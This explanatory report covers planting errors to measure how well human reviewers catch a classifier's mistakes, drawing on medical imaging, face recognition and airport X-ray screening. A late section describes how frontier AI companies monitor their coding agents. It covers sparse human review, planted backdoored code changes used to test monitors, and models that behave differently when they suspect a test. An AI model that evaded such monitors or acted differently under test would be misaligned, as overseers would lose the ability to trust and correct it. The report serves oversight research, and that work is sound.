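Each rate needs its own group of reviewers if the reviewers receive feedback, since Wolfe's results suggest that a high-rate block could affect a later one. Telling people what rate to expect may not work as well as letting them experience it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that expectations from instructions and from experience affect visual search differently. The groups should also see the same proportion of harmful posts where possible. Otherwise, the researcher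 may mistake the effect of seeing more harmful posts for an effect of the classifier's errors.

Evans and colleagues inserted cases slowly, which requires much less extrapolation, but they took nine months to place 100 cases. Even then, the 30% miss rate was based on 50 cancers and had a standard error of about 6.5 points.

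## Matching planted errors to the classifier's real errors

Errors planted at a realistic rate can still produce an unrealistic catch rate if they are easier or harder to spot than the classifier's real errors. For example, if the platform's classifier mostly clears subtle frauds and the experimenter plants crude ones, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. To prevent this, researchers need to know how often the classifier errs and what its errors are like.

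| Feature of the profile | What to record | Example from the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Numbers of false positives and false negatives | 294 and 20 |
| Case type | Subject, format or source of the misjudged cases | Ticket frauds, or threats written inside images |
| Difficulty for people | How often reviewers get the same cases wrong without the classifier | Most people spot a fake bank notice, but few spot a cloned shop |
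| Confidence | The classifier's score | Just below the threshold, or close to zero |
| Stated reason | What the classifier gives as its justification | A true remark about the price that ignores a fee |
| Clustering | Whether errors arrive together | A dozen posts from one scam in an afternoon |

Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can make very different kinds of errors. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products for detecting bleeding in the brain, using 3,902 head scans from a Swedish emergency hospital. Two of the products, A and B, detected 61% and 64% of the bleeds, and each correctly cleared just over 97% of the other scans. But 85 of A's 110 false marks were on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on the large veins nearby, compared with only 7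 of B's 98. B more often marked healthy brain tissue, image artefacts or places where experts could find nothing to explain the mark.

A radiologist who knows what a normal falx looks like could probably dismiss most of A's mistakes, so researchers who planted A's errors would learn little about how people handle B's. Järlevi and colleagues did not test this. When they calculated how well a radiologist and a product would do together, they assumed the radiologist would dismiss every false mark, a catch rate of 100%.

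How hard a case is for people deserves particular attention because machines and people often fail on the same cases. A Norwegian study reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) included 957 breast cancers. The software missed 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (99 of 752), but 55% of those diagnosed between screening rounds (113 of 205). Some of the second group may not have been visible on the mammogram. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three products also detected fewer suspected lung cancers when the lesions were harder to see.

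### Auditing flags and all-clears separately

To estimate a profile, researchers check a sample of the classifier's outputs against reference answers. There are few flags, so checking only those takes less work, but it can be badly misleading because it reveals nothing about the cases the classifier missed. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, audited a language model that had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. Nearly all of its flags were correct, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. The missed advertisements were about twice as long as the ones it caught and often mentioned remote work only once, deep in the text. The missed jobs also paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that it had flagged.

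Researchers therefore also need a random sample of the cleared cases, and it may have to be very large. To estimate the share of all-clears that are wrong, p, to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, they need roughly this many:

sample size = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated such an audit on 1.7 million online comments. Their simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but removed only a third of the toxic ones, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. For that 4.1% error rate, the formula gives about 2,200 comments to check. For the example platform, where 0.21% of all-clears are wrong, it gives about 45,600.

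Stratified sampling reduces the work. Auditors use a second model to score the cleared cases, divide them into groups (strata) by score, and draw a random sample from each. They can then check more cases in the strata where the share of errors is most uncertain. Because this overrepresents some strata, they have to weight the results by the size of each one:

share of all-clears that are wrong = Σ (cases in stratum × share wrong in its sample) ÷ all cleared cases

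*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) uses the same weighting to check matches between faces. In the simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best stratified design needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor scoring model wastes effort but does not bias the estimate. This is because the estimate's validity comes from the weights and the random sampling within each stratum, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains.

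But a few judgments can dominate the result. If auditors check one in 20 of the low-scoring posts, every error they find there counts as 20. In Farahat's audit, a single reading could represent 300 advertisements. The classifier also made these low-scoring errors most confidently, so the least certain part of the profile may matter most for reviewers who take high confidence as a sign of accuracy.

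### Mistakes in the reference answers

An apparent classifier error may be a mistake by the person who labelled the case. In the audit for the *AI Security Leaderboard*, human labellers checked 600 of an automated judge's verdicts on whether a chatbot had given harmful help, and disagreed with 84. Reviewers then labelled those 84 responses again without seeing the judge's verdict or the first label. They found that the judge had been right in 16 of the 74 apparent false negatives and 2 of the 10 apparent false positives. Correcting the labels lowered the judge's measured false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. For one chatbot, GPT-5.5, all five apparent false negatives were labelling mistakes.

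Without this second check, an experimenter who showed reviewers the 74 apparent false negatives would have counted them all as errors. Reviewers who caught 80% of the 58 real errors and correctly accepted the other 16 verdicts would then have had a measured catch rate of 63%.

This second check covered only the disagreements, so it could remove apparent errors but not add any. A second annotator had labelled a fifth of the 600 responses, but the researchers used those labels only to measure how often annotators agreed. The 516 responses on which the judge and the first labeller agreed therefore kept their first labels. In 330 of these, both had found no harmful help. If both were wrong about just 5% of them, or 17 responses, the false negative rate would return to 28.5%. An audit should also relabel a random sample of agreements and correct the error rates accordingly. *Label-Free Role-Aware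 Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) did this for software that separates teachers' speech from students'. Correcting the labels raised the software's score for detecting the teacher from 0.84 to 0.94, though with only one annotator.

The leaderboard's 23.6% miss rate also has to be reweighted to estimate how often the judge misses harmful responses in ordinary use. All the confirmed cases of harmful help came from two chatbots, and for these the researchers deliberately sampled about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. About 28% of the unflagged ones were harmful. If the judge normally flagged only 20% of these chatbots' responses, and the share of harmful responses in each group stayed the same, it would miss about 54% of the harmful ones.

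Leaving cases unchecked when all readers agree can also hide the hardest errors. Järlevi and colleagues re-examined the 385 scans on which at least one radiologist or product had reported or suspected bleeding, but treated the other 3,517 as negative without looking again. The error profile therefore omits any bleed that two radiologists and three products all missed, even though this is the kind of error that human review would fail to catch.

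In Farahat's study, by contrast, most of the model's apparent false positives were correct. The model had flagged some advertisements as remote where employers had not ticked the box for remote work, but 86% of these jobs were remote according to the advertisement's text. A researcher who used these flags as natural false positives would mostly have tested whether reviewers reject correct answers.

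Auditors should not see the classifier's verdict or anything else that might sway them. Farahat's reader judged whether jobs were remote, and those judgments varied with salary about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although the difference could be due to chance.

The label must also match the question reviewers are asked. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted one false claim in the source passages behind each of 300 questions and had chatbots answer from the altered passages. They then asked AI judges to compare the answers with the original passages and look for any factual error. The automatic scoring counted a false positive whenever a judge objected to an answer that had avoided the planted claim. A human check of 25 such objections found no genuine false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. Human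 reviewers could lose marks in the same way if an experimenter plants one mistake in a document and treats everything else as correct.

### Four face-recognition algorithms

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how hard a classifier's natural errors are for people to spot, and how this changes with the classifier's threshold. A face-recognition algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. For each of four commercial algorithms, the researchers found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs of different people. From each of the three score ranges between these thresholds, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, excluding twins.

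The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in comparing faces. Each saw 12 pairs chosen with one algorithm, nine false positives and three real matches, and rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different people to certainly the same person.

The table gives the catch rate in each range. The middle rate comes from the published sensitivity and criterion. The other columns apply these rates to 10 million comparisons of different people.

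| Share of different people wrongly matched at the range's two thresholds | False positives in the range | Catch rate | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 91.5% | 765 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 900 | About 90% | About 93 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 90 | 79% | 19 |

Edakoth and colleagues describe the result for the strictest range inconsistently. They say that reviewers detected about 80% of the false positives, which agrees with the table, but also that detection rates fell by more than half compared with lower thresholds. Detection actually fell from 91.5% to 79%, or by about a seventh, while the share of false positives that reviewers accepted more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%.

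The lower catch rate is not a reason to choose a looser threshold, because a stricter one lets far fewer wrong matches through. With the threshold at 1 in 1,000, all three ranges produce false positives, and about 877 remain after review. With the threshold at 1 in 100,000, 19 remain. Each figure leaves out up to ten false positives that score above the one-in-a-million threshold, which the study did not test. Reviewers catch a smaller share at the stricter threshold because it mostly removes errors they would have caught anyway.

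Reviewers also became worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart, with d′ falling from 1.81 in the lowest range to 1.24 in the highest. Edakoth and colleagues also say that reviewers applied a less cautious criterion to the highest range, but reviewers could not have known which range they were judging because the pairs came in random order. The calculated criterion had to shift once people accepted more false positives, because the researchers compared all three ranges with the same real matches.

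The catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a judgment that the people were different, and therefore as a catch. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made reviewers more willing to judge a pair different. They also rejected a third of the real matches. On the other hand, the false positives were the hardest in each range, and trained examiners would probably do better.

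At these thresholds, all four algorithms failed to recognise the same person no more than 1% of the time, but some algorithms' errors were easier to spot than others'. Judging from the published figures, reviewers in the strictest range caught about 84% of algorithm A's false positives, 83% of D's, 76% of B's and 71% of C's. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider both an algorithm's accuracy and how well people can check its errors. This is sensible advice, but each percentage is based on only three pairs of faces. With about 200 reviewers per algorithm, the study shows convincingly that some pairs were harder than others, but a different three pairs could easily have changed the algorithms' order.

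Reviewers never saw an algorithm's decision or score, so the study measured how detectable the errors were, not how much people rely on the algorithm. Its results provide an unaided baseline. Comparing them with results from a second group who saw the same pairs labeled "match" would show how many more errors people accept when they see the algorithm's decision.

### Weighting catch rates by the real mix

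Once researchers know the error profile and the catch rate for each kind of error, they can estimate how many of the classifier's real errors reviewers would catch:

expected catch rate = Σ (stratum's share of real errors × catch rate in that stratum)

Suppose the strata are errors that are easy, medium and hard for people, and that the experimenter planted mostly easy ones.

| Stratum | Catch rate | Share of planted errors | Share of real errors |
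|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall catch rate | | 65% | 41% |

The study would report a catch rate of 65%, but reviewers who treated each stratum at work as they did in the study would catch only 41% of the classifier's real errors.

Weighting corrects the average, but the estimate is still imprecise if few of the planted errors are hard. With 100 planted errors in the mix above, only ten are hard, yet they get half the weight in the corrected estimate. If the judgments are independent, the estimate's standard error is about 7.0 percentage points. Planting 100 errors in the real proportions would reduce it to 4.3.

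Researchers should define difficulty by how people perform, for example by having a separate group judge the cases without the classifier. An experimenter's own difficulty labels may not be comparable across types of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark of 357 errors planted in scientific papers, each labelled subtle, clear or blatant, and warns that a subtle mistake in an equation may not be as hard to find as a subtle mistake in a citation.

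The calculation also assumes that the planted errors include some from every stratum of real ones. If the experimenter had planted no hard errors, the other two strata would contribute 31 percentage points to the expected catch rate, and the hard ones could add anything from 0 to 50. The experimenter would then know only that the rate was between 31% and 81%. Assuming that reviewers catch the missing kinds of error at the average rate would hide this uncertainty.

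Another assumption is that the mix of errors doesn't change how people behave within a stratum. Reviewers who keep seeing obvious mistakes might decide the classifier is hopeless and examine every case more closely, including the hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with 577 people. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, always either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

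The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Failures on simple diagrams lowered it only slightly more than failures on complex ones (23 cents against 25, p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues expected a larger difference because two earlier studies found that people judge a model less accurate after it fails on easy tasks. Their result offers some support for the assumption, but bidding to use a tool is different from checking its answers. A direct test would give two groups the same hard errors, add easy errors for one group and medium errors for the other, and compare how often each group catches the hard ones.

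### Replaying, editing and generating errors

Planted errors in a stratum must also be about as easy to catch as the natural errors they represent. Whether they are depends partly on how researchers obtain the planted errors.

| Method | What remains natural | What may not match |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the classifier's past errors | The case, verdict, score and reason | Frequency, and any kind of error that nobody has found |
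| Edit correct outputs | The case | Difficulty, score and reason |
| Generate new cases | Only the verdict and reason, if the real classifier supplies them | The case, and how common each type is |

Planted errors match a classifier's real errors most closely when they are replays of the real ones. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, collected ten scans with false marks from a Munich clinic that routinely used software to find aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The software had mistaken harmless features such as looped vessels for aneurysms. Nine radiologists read these scans and ten others with and without the software. In each session they had the software for only half of the scans, so practice could not favour either condition. The three least experienced radiologists were certain that the falsely marked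 spot was healthy in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced were certain in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions.

Kim and colleagues found the scans by searching the text of radiologists' reports. This takes little effort, but it can favour errors that somebody has already recognised. If a radiologist had believed a false mark, the report would probably have described an aneurysm, and the software would have appeared correct. The search also could not find aneurysms that both the software and the radiologist had missed. Researchers therefore need to draw a replay set from a random audit if they want to estimate a catch rate, rather than only show that false marks can mislead people.

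Editing gives researchers more control over the direction and number of errors, but they usually edit cases that the classifier got right, which may be easier to judge than the ones it gets wrong. They can reduce this problem by choosing cases with scores near the threshold, or cases that resemble errors from the audit. Duolingo's researchers attached fake alerts to clean exam sessions, which were very different from both kinds of case.

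Generating errors is the only practical way to study types of error that are too rare to collect. One approach starts from a list of types, but the choice of types can determine the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. Without omissions on the list, the systems together would have caught every error. Litvak notes that nobody knows how this mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers.

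A language model can instead tailor errors to each document. Errors from a fixed list may have little to do with what a paper argues, so *FLAWS* (2025) used models to write more than 13,000 errors that undermined the main claims of 623 scientific papers. These errors are more relevant to each paper, but how often each kind appears still depends on the model and its instructions.

Researchers can test whether a generator covers the natural errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for arithmetic. The researchers took 100 worked multiplications in which a model had made a mistake, stopped each just before the mistake, and had their generator propose 10,000 wrong next steps. These nearly always included the model's actual mistake. Models trained on generated errors still did not learn to correct their own. The study tested language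 models rather than human reviewers, but its result suggests that matching the content of natural errors may not be enough.

Testing reviewers on some natural errors as well is safer. *OptArgus* (2026) uses both planted and natural errors to test an automated detector of mistakes in mathematical models of planning problems. One test set contains a single planted mistake per problem, and another contains 6,292 attempts by 13 language models at 484 problems, which experts checked by hand. Researchers could similarly compare how often human reviewers catch replayed natural errors and generated ones in the same stratum. If the rates differ, the generated errors are a poor substitute in that stratum, and researchers can adjust them before using them in strata for which no natural errors are available.

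One compromise is to adapt Selvam and Ghosh's procedure. They altered the passages rather than the answers, so the chatbots made the mistakes in their own words. A researcher could remove the handling fee from a ticket seller's post, run the classifier on the altered version, and show reviewers its all-clear and reason beside the original post. The wording and confidence would be the classifier's own. But the method doesn't always produce the intended error. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, only about half of the chatbots' answers straightforwardly repeated the planted claim. The classifier might also have flagged the original post correctly, in which case reviewers would see an error it wouldn't have made.

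### When the classifier changes

An error profile describes one version of a classifier at one threshold. Zeng and colleagues combined studies of a program that scores mammograms for suspicion of cancer, on a scale up to 10. When the threshold rose from 3 to 9, false positives fell from 72% of all examinations to 11%, while false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. At the same threshold, later versions of the program appeared to miss fewer cancers and flag more healthy women than an early one, although the versions were tested on different women's mammograms.

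After an update, researchers can repeat the audit and put the new shares into the formula. Suppose the classifier in the earlier example makes 100 errors a week, and an update removes all 20 easy errors and half of the 30 medium ones. That leaves 65 errors, 15 medium and 50 hard. The expected catch rate falls from 41% to 27%, but fewer errors remain after review, between 47 and 48 instead of 59. A manager who watched only the catch rate might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become careless.

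Catch rates measured before a classifier is updated may not hold afterward, because reviewers learn where a classifier tends to fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year that an AI system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor's habit of trusting the system for this group becomes dangerous. Researchers therefore need to remeasure catch rates for the kinds of case on which the new version has started to fail, ideally both soon after the update and once reviewers have had time to adapt.

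### Departing from the real mix on purpose

Some errors are so harmful that researchers should plant more of them than the profile contains. Suppose 1% of the platform's false negatives are credible threats of violence. A matched set of 100 planted errors would include about one threat, which is too few to show how reviewers handle them. The platform could plant 60 and either report their catch rate separately or give them a weight of 1% in any overall estimate. If reviewers caught all 60, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, because the upper 95% confidence limit with no misses is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To lower that limit to 1%, reviewers would have to catch all of 300 planted threats.

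A study with an unrealistic mix of errors can still show that an effect exists. Sánchez says the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues has strong internal validity, but warns against applying its figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

Success in a stress test is less informative than failure. Reviewers who see 60 threats will probably start looking for them, as people do when any target becomes more common. If they still miss a fifth of the threats, they are likely to miss at least that share at work, where threats are rare. If they catch every threat, they may have done so only because the test put them on alert.

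## Planted errors in working review systems

Many airports test baggage screeners every day with threat image projection, a technique in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. It has produced far more data than any of the experiments described so far, and AI safety researchers now cite it as a precedent for testing the people who review AI agents.

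### How threat image projection works

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe a procedure at a European airport that aimed to project images of prohibited items into 2.9% of cabin bags. When security officers, called screeners, suspected a prohibited item, they pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it, since the bag might also contain a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, report that a message reveals the missed item when a screener doesn't respond in time.

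A screener's score is the share of projected items they detect. Airports also hope projections will improve performance by giving screeners feedback and showing them threats more often, since people tend to miss rare targets.

A projected gun is a planted threat, but often no classifier has cleared the bag. The machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automated explosive detection, so screeners who missed a projected gun had not relied on an all-clear. Their scores were therefore closer to an unaided baseline. On a machine that marks suspicious items automatically, a projected threat left unmarked would be a planted false negative.

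However, Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected item. A screener could correctly suspect a real bomb, press the button, learn that the item wasn't projected, and wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

Planting errors permanently avoids the problem of predicting how people behave at the normal error rate from a study with a higher one. If an airport always projects items into about 3% of bags, that is the normal rate for its screeners, and any real weapon appears among the same bags. The results need no adjustment for rarity, as long as screeners can't tell projections from real weapons by their appearance.

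### How many trials a reliable score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They wanted to know how many trials an airport needs before it can tell good screeners from weaker ones. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance due to chance)

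If everyone had the same ability, all the variation would be chance and reliability would be zero. If chance played no part, reliability would be 1.

Nobody can observe true scores directly. Buser and colleagues therefore split each screener's trials into two random halves and calculated how strongly the scores on the two halves correlated across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts the reliability of a longer test:

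new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. The formula follows from the definition of reliability, because making a test k times longer divides the variance due to chance by k but leaves the true differences between people unchanged.

In one of the airport's analyses, 50 trials gave a reliability of 0.43. The formula predicts 0.60 for 100 trials and 0.70 for about 155. It assumes that all trials measure the same ability and that errors on different trials are unrelated, which might not hold when every bag is different and screeners' skills change over time. But its predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues observed for various numbers of trials.

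They then calculated how many trials each screener would need in a half-year. The table shows the share of screeners who completed enough trials in the first and last of the eight half-years.

| Target reliability | Trials needed, first half-year | Screeners with enough | Trials needed, last half-year | Screeners with enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 84% | 189 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 75% | 324 | 18% |
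| 0.9 | 357 | 48% | 728 | 0% |

At a projection rate of 2.9%, a screener has to examine about 3,200 bags to encounter 93 projected items, and about 11,200 to encounter 324.

The number of trials needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled because screeners' scores rose and became more alike. Suppose screeners detect an average of 85% of projected items, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Over 100 trials, chance adds a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so reliability is 25 ÷ (25 + 12.75), or 0.66. If the average rises to 93% and the standard deviation of true rates falls to 3 points, each score becomes more precise, because chance adds only about 2.6 points. But reliability falls to 0.58 because the true differences between screeners shrink even more, which makes it harder to tell from the scores who is better.

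Screeners may have improved through training, experience or selection, or they may have come to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of each weapon. The average screener saw 345 projections per half-year. At that rate, a screener who worked all four years would have seen each weapon about four times if the airport replaced little more than the stated minimum of 10% of images a year. Buser and colleagues could not determine how much familiarity contributed to the improvement. They recommend replacing more of the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

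### Scores and real weapons

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at recognising projections. Buser and colleagues checked this against 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through security in their bags. The odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score. If an average screener finds 79% of real items, a screener one standard deviation above average would find roughly 85%, and one standard deviation below would find roughly 72%.

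Buser and colleagues' analysis is better evidence than existed before. A 2017 study they cite found a modest correlation between projection scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another. But their analysis used an average of 1,072 projected items per screener, so a score from 100 items would predict less well.

The projection scores ranked screeners usefully but overstated how many real items screeners would find. Screeners averaged 79% in the covert tests, while their projection scores averaged higher, reaching about 90% in the later half-years. As Buser and colleagues point out, an airport should not expect a screener with a score of 90% to detect 90% of real threats.

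The 79% also depends on which items the auditors chose and where they hid them, so it is not a natural catch rate. The airport graded the tests by complexity. For guns at one type of checkpoint, the statistical model implies that an average screener would find about 82% in the simplest tests, 61% in moderately complex ones and 35% in the most complex. A determined attacker might hide a weapon as carefully as the auditors did in their hardest tests.

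Projected items may be easier to find partly because some look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 24% showed an artefact, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. They found at least one of these faults in 34% of the images.

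The faults were concentrated in images where the machine had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray. Of these images, 65% had a fault, compared with 8% of those where it had projected the weapon onto a bag. An airport could therefore remove many of the unrealistic images by projecting fewer weapons onto trays, but it would learn less about how well screeners search trays.

The 34% may overstate how often screeners notice a projection at work. The raters had an hour of instruction on artefacts, could highlight the weapon with a red frame and were not under time pressure. When asked whether an image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14%. Even so, a screener who learns to look for artefacts may score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

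Scores can therefore be too high for everyone and still rank most people correctly. The table shows four imaginary screeners. In the projection test, 80% of the weapons are easy to find, compared with only half of real weapons.

| Screener | Easy weapons found | Hard weapons found | Projection score | Real weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 75% | 94% | 87% |
| B | 96% | 60% | 89% | 78% |
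| C | 92% | 45% | 83% | 69% |
| D | 99% | 52% | 90% | 76% |

Screeners A, B and C rank in the same order on both measures, although each finds fewer real weapons than the score suggests. Screener D is unusually good at spotting obvious weapons, perhaps by recognising artefacts, and so scores higher than B on the projection test but finds fewer real weapons than B. The covert tests suggest that screeners like D are too rare to make the scores useless.

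Reweighting the results to match the real mix of easy and hard items would correct the measured detection rate, but the airport would have to know that mix. The airport also can't calculate screeners' sensitivity or criterion, because it has no measure of false alarms. The system counted how often screeners rejected bags without projections, but many of those bags contained oversized liquids or other prohibited items.

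Some airports avoid this problem in hold baggage screening by showing complete images of prepared bags, some with weapons and some without. Staff can remove unrealistic images beforehand, and each time a screener flags a harmless bag, it counts as a false alarm. In cabin screening, the bag on the belt is real, and the screener has to deal with whatever else is in it.

### Planting flaws in the work of AI agents

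AI companies now delegate much of their coding and research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Automated monitors read the agents' records and flag suspicious ones, and people review a small selection. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose testing this arrangement with planted errors.

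Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal agents' coding records are sent for human review. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50. Anthropic doesn't publish the total, so the researchers infer from the flag rate that there are 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

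It isn't necessarily a problem if people read only a small share of the records, because most may be harmless and the monitors may select the right ones. To check this, Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies deliberately plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout their agents' activity and report the share of flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers missed. Governments could use this figure to judge whether human review still works as agents take over more of the research.

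Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures of varying severity in real agents' records. According to Pistillo and colleagues, no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review stages of its process, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

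The proposed measure needs a more exact definition. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, with these results.

| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 1,000 |
| Flagged by a monitor | 800 |
| Passed on to a person after automated filtering | 400 |
| Recognised by that person | 360 |

The human reviewers catch 90% of the planted flaws they read, but only 36% of all the planted flaws. Pistillo and colleagues in one place define their measure as the share of flaws that neither monitors nor people identify. Under that definition, the miss rate here is only 20%, because every flaw that a monitor flagged counts as caught, including the 400 that nobody read. If a person has to act before anything happens, the relevant miss rate is 64%. A company should therefore publish the number of flaws remaining after each stage.

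If a company published only the final figure, readers would also learn little about the reviewers. If people read 50 randomly selected records out of every 100,000 flagged, they would on average see fewer than one of the 800 flagged flaws. Automated filters are supposed to pass on the most serious cases, so the actual selection isn't random, but a company may still have to insert some flaws directly into the reviewers' queue.

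If planted flaws made up 1% of the 50 records that people read each week, collecting 100 judgments of them would take nearly four years. At 10% it would take 20 weeks, but reviewers might then start to expect planted flaws. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect a test.

They also propose planting flawed recommendations for decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model, and recording how often people override them. These decisions matter more than a single code change, but they are rarer. A company that makes ten of them a year could plant only a few flawed recommendations before they became a large share of the total. It would also have to track how people respond to sound recommendations.

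A company that writes its own test can make the test too easy, so outsiders could choose the flaws instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators access to a company's internal systems and staff similar to what its own employees have. The evaluators could then check whether flagged records reach a suitable reviewer quickly enough to prevent harm. Because they would know when a planted flaw began, they could measure this delay as well as check whether anyone noticed the flaw.

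### Keeping planted errors from causing harm

Unlike a mistake in a laboratory study, a reviewer's mistake in a working system can affect a real person unless someone stops the decision from taking effect. Duolingo's researchers avoided this by using only exam sessions with certified scores. If the ticket platform plants a false flag on a harmless post, its software has to intercept the reviewer's decision before the seller loses the post. A planted violation should be visible only to reviewers, and a deliberately flawed code change should be kept in a copy that never reaches users.

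A reviewer who catches a planted error can also set off a harmful response. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's main airport saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have revealed a test, but the software failed to display the words "This is a test". According to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*, she told her supervisor, and officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours. When the checkpoints reopened, no planes had left for more than an hour, and all arrivals were at least 90 minutes late. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, adds that staff searched the bags on the belt by hand and found nothing before they evacuated the airport.

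The screener acted correctly. The system for revealing tests failed, and it seems to have had no effective backup. An organisation that plants errors should keep a separate, up-to-date list of them that someone on duty can consult when the normal message fails. If that person can't confirm that an alarm is a test, staff should treat it as real.

Planted errors also take up time that reviewers could spend on real cases. At an airport, this means a few more seconds on some bags. But if an AI company's reviewers can check only 50 records a week, five planted ones replace a tenth of the real records they could have checked. The company could avoid this by adding staff during the test.

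### Telling staff and correcting the records

Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied knew that projections measured their performance, but not which bags contained one. Duolingo's proctors did not know that any alerts were fake. Secrecy can show normal behaviour more accurately in a single study, but it is harder to justify in a permanent programme. Staff will eventually discover the tests, and may then doubt every unusual case or resent having been deceived. Telling staff that tests occur has little downside once the tests are a routine part of the job, provided nothing identifies the individual items.

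In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the UK data protection regulator (the ICO) lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful. It also advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them.

Such logs have to distinguish planted cases from real ones. If the platform leaves invented violations in its statistics, violations will appear more common than they are. If it later trains the classifier on reviewers' decisions, the classifier will learn from any false flags they accepted. And if a fake alert stays in an exam candidate's file, a future reviewer may take it as a sign of earlier suspicion. The platform should therefore give each planted item a hidden label, delete it from the person's file and exclude it from statistics and training data. It still needs a separate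 record of the test so that it can explain the results and correct any mistakes.

### Limiting discipline

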